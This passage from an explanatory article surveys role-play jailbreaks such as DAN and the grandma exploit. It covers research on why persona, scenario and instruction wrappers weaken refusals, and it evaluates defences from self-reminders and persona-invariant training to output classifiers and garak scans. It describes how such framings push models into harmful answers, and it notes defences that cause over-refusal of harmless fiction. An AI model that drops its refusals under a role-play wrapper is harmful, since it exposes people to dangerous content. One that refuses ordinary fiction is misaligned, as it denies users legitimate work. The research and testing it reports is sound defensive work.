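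Nardo also conjectured that the switch tends to be permanent. A polite character is never rude, so a single rude line rules it out. A rude character may be polite for a while, so it remains possible after any number of polite lines. This seems to imply that any long conversation must end with the rude character.

The switch from a polite character to a rude one is not inevitable, as readers pointed out to Nardo. Suppose the model starts with equal chances of a character who is always polite and one who is rude half the time. Every polite line halves the odds of the rude character, from 1:1 to 1:2, then 1:4. The chance that a rude line ever appears never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts. Nardo accepted this, though a model that can see only the recent text is more likely to switch, because it loses the earlier evidence of politeness.

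The central claim is also open to doubt. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* suggests that it fails for simple properties when the training text already contains both the property and its opposite, as seems to be true of politeness and rudeness.

### How a few lines could change the character

A toy calculation shows how a short wrapper could have a large effect. Suppose a model gives a rebellious character a 1% chance and its default assistant 99%, which makes the odds 1 to 99. A user adds five lines of text, each of which fits the rebel three times better than the assistant. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by three for each line:

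odds = (1 / 99) × 3⁵ = 243 / 99

probability = 243 / (243 + 99) ≈ 0.71

The rebel's probability rises to about 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and 71% after each successive line. If its starting probability had been a tenth as high, reaching 71% would have taken about two more lines.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that there are only two characters, that the model updates exactly as Bayes' rule says, that each line counts as fresh evidence even if it repeats the one before, and that no line fits the assistant better. A refusal from the model would fit the assistant better, so it would undo some of the shift. A model that has learned to recognise a jailbreak may also refuse because of the same five lines.

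Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They describe a model's output P as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt, like the 1% above. They prove that if α is above zero and the two parts are different enough, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋ does. The number of sentences it needs is

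(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β is a minimum for how strongly an average sentence from the bad part points to that part, and ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to it. Because α is inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences. Wolf and colleagues also show that in a conversation the user needs more text, since the model's own well-behaved replies count against the bad part.

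The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2. They could not separate a real model into its two parts, so they trained a copy to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original model, it began to behave badly too after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. But the traits they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the prompts were strings of statements expressing those traits. A wrapper like DAN asks for a dangerous answer without giving any examples of one, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about role-play jailbreaks.

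The experiment also bears on the Waluigi effect. The estimated β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. This is weaker than Nardo's claim, because the pretrained model already needed little pushing to behave badly. No one has tested whether training for a property ever makes its opposite easier to reach overall. The claim that the switch is permanent rested mostly on anecdotes about Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

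### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters in the activations of three safety-trained open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the mean of these role averages to the model's default assistant. A model's position along it shows how assistant-like its current character is.

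Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks using 1,100 combinations of persona and question from the prompts of Shah and colleagues. The combinations got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers, usually because the model still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. This shows that the position of the activations affects the answer, rather than just being correlated with it.

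The axis gives the simulator view some of the support it lacked by showing that characters still matter after safety training. When Lu and colleagues applied it to models with only pretraining, the models wrote more like therapists and consultants. The assistant seems to be built partly from helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

To keep a model near its assistant, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

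h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer (one stage of the model's computation), v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum position. If the position is above τ, the second term is zero and the activations don't change. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units in the assistant's direction.

Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a large effect for a simple change, but roughly a quarter to a third of the attempts would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result might be somewhat worse on new prompts. One would also expect capping to make a model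 worse at writing fiction, but none of the tests measured this.

A role's distance from the assistant only partly explains how much it weakens refusals. When Qwen played a role in one turn and received a harmful question in the next, roles further from the assistant led to more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

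The study also gives some reason to doubt that evidence for a character builds up gradually over a conversation. In simulated ordinary conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the change from the previous reply (an R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. This is not decisive, since each message also reflects what came earlier, and models did drift over many turns of therapy-like or philosophical talk. The finding is less relevant to DAN, which delivers all its lines in a single message.

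One case goes against Nardo's idea of a permanent switch. A jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of inside information and give unethical answers. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

### Where the refusal gets lost

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, asked whether a model still detects that a request is harmful during role-play. They tested four small open models with four wrappers, which presented the request as part of an academic analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. The models' refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without a wrapper and from 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers.

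For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the contrast between harmful and harmless. They then measured how much of the usual contrast remained inside the wrapper, where 1 means full strength and 0 means none.

| Where they measured | Wrapper overturned the refusal | Model still refused |
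|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75 to 0.80 | |
| Where the answer begins | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

These figures cover the three models that still refused some of the wrapped requests. The contrast was still strong while these models read the request, but most of it was gone by the time the answer began. It weakened less when the model went on to refuse.

Restoring the missing contrast at the start of the answer brought refusals back, and in the best settings it did so for every request. Removing the contrast from plain requests stopped most refusals in some settings. These results are good evidence that the contrast helps cause the refusal. But the researchers built and tested the repair on the same requests, so they have not shown that it would work on new ones.

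The comparison is also flawed because the plain requests came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant and the wrapped ones did not, so the wrapper was not the only thing that changed. This is less worrying because Gemma, which doesn't accept system messages, had none in either case and showed the same pattern (0.80 and 0.11). A bigger concern is that related edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. One edit that offset the effect of the fictional scenario raised these refusals by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

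### Where the accounts differ

Under each of these accounts, a role-play jailbreak can work without hiding the request or uncovering a secret personality. But their predictions differ about which part of the role-play framing weakens the refusal.

For these four wrappers, at least, the contrast was not already weak at the request, as it should have been if role-play worked because the model failed to recognise harm in an unfamiliar setting. Mismatched generalization could still apply in a narrower form, in which the model recognises the harm but has not learned to refuse in that setting.

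Under the simulator view, the character should matter most, whereas under competing objectives, instructions about the task and the form of the answer should matter more. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the parts of their wrappers separately. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4, but adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. These results favour competing objectives, but less strongly than they first appear to, because the persona was added last, when fewer refusals were left to overturn, and because a scenario with no named character still implies what sort of person is speaking.

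The mixture theory also implies that prompts with more text in character should weaken refusals more. Shen and colleagues saw no such pattern, though much of a long prompt may be repetition that adds no new evidence for the persona.

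## Defences and how they are tested

A developer can try to stop a role-play jailbreak in several ways. A classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful text, can check the request before it reaches the chatbot and the answer before it reaches the user. Extra instructions can restate the chatbot's rules, and further training can change how it responds to characters and stories. All of these defences have drawbacks, usually extra computing or more refusals of harmless requests.

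### Checking the request

A detector may do better if it has a list of known tricks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations from an exercise in which 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model. About half of the 1,364 conversations used impersonation or fiction, and 15.1% of those succeeded, compared with 6.4% of those that used no technique. DAN prompts worked in 7 of 22 conversations.

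The researchers then showed GPT-5 only the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 60 of them (65.9%). When its instructions included a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, it detected 71 (78.0%), catching 13 it had previously missed but missing 2 it had previously caught.

The test included no harmless conversations, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that false alarms are less serious than missed attacks, but this is hard to accept for role-play, where harmless requests presumably far outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose 1,000 of a million role-play conversations are jailbreaks, and a detector catches 78% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 780 jailbreaks and flag 9,990 harmless conversations, so over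 90% of its alarms would be false.

Checking wording alone is a poor way to reduce those false alarms, because a novelist who wants dialogue for a ruthless smuggler may also ask for a character without scruples and tell the model to stay in role. Chowdhury and colleagues paired harmful and harmless requests that had the same wrapper, so a detector could tell them apart only by judging what the user wants to know.

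### Reminding the model

The easiest defence is to add a few sentences to the instructions. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put a short text before and after the user's message, telling ChatGPT to act responsibly and not to produce harmful or misleading content. They tested it with 58 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, each combined with ten harmful requests.

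| Model | Attack success without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 more than 20% of the time, so 67.2% overstates how well a typical prompt worked. The fall to 19.3% is still large. The reminder helped Vicuna much less, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the model's training having put little emphasis on safety.

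A later test found a smaller effect. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, put a description of a kind, honest character in the system prompt of LRC-4B, a small open model. The average attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 33.0%.

A reminder requires very little extra computation. It barely changed GPT-3.5's scores on translation and summarising, though accuracy on one test of logical inference fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, perhaps because the model gave more cautious answers. None of these tests used harmless fiction or role-play, where over-refusal would be most likely.

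The reminder generally held up against two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore the instructions around them. It did much worse when the role-play was spread over several steps, with the role established before the request arrived. In a test of whether ChatGPT would reveal email addresses, the reminder cut the success rate of a single jailbreak prompt from 62.6% to 21.0%, but that of a multistep version only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

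In the same study, the 30 prompts that demanded two replies worked about as well as the other 28. This is some evidence against the idea that DAN's paired answer weakens refusals, but the prompts also differed in other ways. Adding the two-reply format to an otherwise identical prompt would be a stronger test.

### Training on known jailbreaks

Refusal training gives the model examples of jailbreak prompts paired with refusals. OpenAI was already doing something like this in early 2023. According to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), its researchers had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

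The main weakness is that a model may learn the examples too narrowly or too broadly. Claude v1.3 did both, refusing even harmless requests inside role-play while remaining open to other attacks. Refusal training can also be shallow, mostly changing the first few words of the answer. After Pang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B ordinary refusal training, it answered 6.5% of plainly harmful requests. When they forced its answers to begin with an agreeable phrase, it answered 65.1%.

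*Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that training-based defences are costly to maintain as personas and attacks change, and that they can make a model worse at staying in character. The second problem matters to anyone who uses a chatbot for fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models play villains badly, and safety training is a plausible cause.

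### Persona-Invariant Alignment

A method from May 2026 aims at the persona itself. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from the idea that a model should be as safe with a persona as without one. An automated search finds personas that get harmful answers, and the model then trains on them. The main new element is a penalty for answering differently when a persona is present:

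penalty = D(π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q))

Here q is a harmful request, p is a persona, and π gives the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model can only refuse or comply. It refuses a request 98% of the time without a persona and 10% of the time with one. The penalty is

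0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.90) ≈ 2.16

If training raises the model's refusal rate under the persona to 90%, the penalty falls to about 0.05. It would be zero if the model refused equally often with and without the persona.

The penalty is one-sided because training treats the probabilities without a persona as fixed. Otherwise the model could also reduce the penalty by refusing plain requests less often.

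Li and colleagues combine the penalty with two common kinds of training. One teaches the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and the other teaches it to copy good answers to harmless requests. About a third of the harmless examples also use personas, so that the model does not learn to treat every persona as a threat.

The method was tested on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with personas that were not in the training data. The table also shows how often each model refused harmless requests.

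| Training | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Copying good answers only | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Full method without the penalty | 9.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. The penalty lowered attack success by a further 4.5 percentage points for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama. It also slightly reduced over-refusal, which is unusual for a safety measure, but both models still refused more harmless requests than they did before training. Llama's refusals rose from 12.9% to 21.9% on 210 harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks.

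The models still seem able to do ordinary role-play after the defensive training. On a role-play test, the score for staying in character fell from 2.83 to 2.82 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 for Llama. The search for personas took five hours, and the training then took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards. The training adds no computation when the model is in use.

The method worked less well on prompts written by people. On the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, it reduced the attack success rate from 32.9% to 14.0% against Qwen and from 13.3% to 3.2% against Llama. One possible reason is that such prompts do more than assign a persona. In the wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues analysed, the scenario and the instructions contributed more than the persona did, and a penalty aimed at personas may not cover the other two.

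### Training a safe character

Safe-role fine-tuning, published in October 2026, uses role-play as a defence. If a jailbreak works by replacing the assistant with another character, a more firmly established assistant should be harder to replace. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas activation capping does something similar while the model is running.

Pang and colleagues had a large language model invent an honest, kind and capable character and answer about 600 questions from personality and values surveys as that character. They rewrote many of the questions as everyday situations, such as meeting the neighbours after a move, and added 240 refusals of harmful requests. They trained the target model on the questions and answers without showing it the character's description, so it had to learn the character from the answers.

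The comparison model was trained on ordinary conversations and on refusals of the same 240 requests. This table shows attack success rates for 1,170 harmful requests placed in jailbreak templates, including DAN.

| Model | Before | Refusal training | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| LRC-4B | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
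| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

The safe role worked best on models without much earlier safety training. The two Instruct models, which already had such training, did better with plain refusal training, and Qwen3 gained nothing from the safe role. This is a serious limitation because the chatbots people use have all had safety training. Pang and colleagues suggest that these models already have a settled character, and that changing a character is harder than creating one.

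When its reply was forced to begin agreeably, Gemma gave harmful answers 23.3% of the time with the safe role, compared with 65.1% after refusal training. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct did worse with the safe role, giving harmful answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% after refusal training.

It also caused less over-refusal than refusal training did. Llama fully answered 54.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 30.0% after refusal training. Pang and colleagues left the original models out of this comparison because those models already answered such requests readily, so even the better method seems to have made the models a good deal less helpful.

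Training LRC-4B takes under five minutes on one graphics card. But neither this study nor Li and colleagues' tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it is unclear how well either method would work on the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

### Checking the answer

Checking the model's answer has a clear advantage over checking the user's request, because the check can largely ignore the story. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous whether a chemist or a grandmother recites them. The check must also ignore the character's style, which OpenAI's 2023 moderation filter probably failed to do.

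A model can also give a harmful answer to a harmless request. Chowdhury and colleagues put harmless requests into the scenario and instructions of one of their wrappers, a security exercise, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. The model refused almost none of them, and the grader judged 31.4% of the answers harmful because the wrapper itself steered the model towards describing an attack. Checking only the user's question would have missed these answers.

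Noticing a danger is not enough to stop a model from giving a harmful answer. Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which role-playing models acknowledged a risk in their written reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. A separate check can then block the answer.

One simple version prompts the model to judge its own answer. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 60.1% to 21.7%, but it required running the model again for every answer. *SELF-GUARD*, a method from 2024, reduces this extra computation by training the model to end each answer with a tag that marks it as harmful or harmless.

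Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, check both the request and the answer. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list focuses on weapons capable of mass casualties, so the classifiers are not meant to stop a persona from swearing or giving bad legal advice. A successor from 2026 evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation that led to it. To reduce computation, it runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

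### Scanning a model with garak

Developers can test a model against many known attacks automatically. One free tool for this is garak, a scanner from NVIDIA. A scan has four main steps:

1. A generator connects garak to the model.
2. A probe sends the model prompts designed to make it fail in a particular way. An optional "buff" can first paraphrase, translate or encode them.
3. A detector checks each response for that failure.
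4. garak collects the results in a report.

Garak's DAN probes use prompts written by the online community. Its documentation includes, as an example, a version of DAN 5.0's token game that starts from 25 tokens. One probe, Ablation_Dan_11_0, tries combinations of the parts of a DAN 11.0 prompt. Other probes use the grandma exploit, for instance to ask for Windows product keys.

According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, each probe has a stated goal and a setting that determines whether the default scan includes it. A model can therefore do well on the default scan without being tested on the excluded probes.

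The score also depends on the detector. Suppose a probe gets 200 responses and the detector flags 30, a measured attack success rate of 15%. Suppose also that a check by hand shows that the detector catches 80% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. If t is the true rate, then

0.80t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.15

t = 0.10 / 0.75 ≈ 0.133

About 27 responses were real jailbreaks. The detector caught 21 of them, missed 5 or 6, and raised about 9 false alarms. If it had flagged only 10 responses, or 5%, all 10 could have been false alarms. The real difference between flagged rates of 5% and 15% is therefore larger than it looks. A gap between 5% and 4% may not reflect a real difference.

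Detectors that search for set phrases are easy to run but crude. Chowdhury and colleagues' first screen searched answers for 20 patterns typical of refusals and 11 typical of step-by-step instructions. They note that passing this screen does not show that an answer is harmful, since an answer can pass and still be off topic or useless. Similarly, a detector that searches for text in the format of a product key cannot show whether the key works.

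When the detector is itself a language model, a jailbroken model may invent a criminal-sounding answer and the detector may accept it as genuine. Yan, Sun and colleagues raise this concern in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*.

### Old prompts and new ones

A model can pass a test of old prompts because its developer has trained it on those prompts or blocked their wording. The prompts in the DAN probes have been public for years, so a low attack success rate on them is weak evidence of general resistance. A high rate is more informative because it shows that the model is still vulnerable to attacks anyone can find.

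In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 7B answered none of 509 harmful requests when asked directly, and 32.9% of the jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. When the researchers searched for personas that worked on this model, it answered 95.9% of the 509 requests. The share of these requests that Llama answered rose from 0.8% to 43.8%.

garak partly addresses this by including probes that adapt during a scan as well as fixed ones. A stronger test has people or programs attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. Xie and colleagues tried this on a small scale with their two attacks on the reminder. Li and colleagues tested their trained models on a set of personas prepared in advance, and a new search aimed at those models might well find some that work better.
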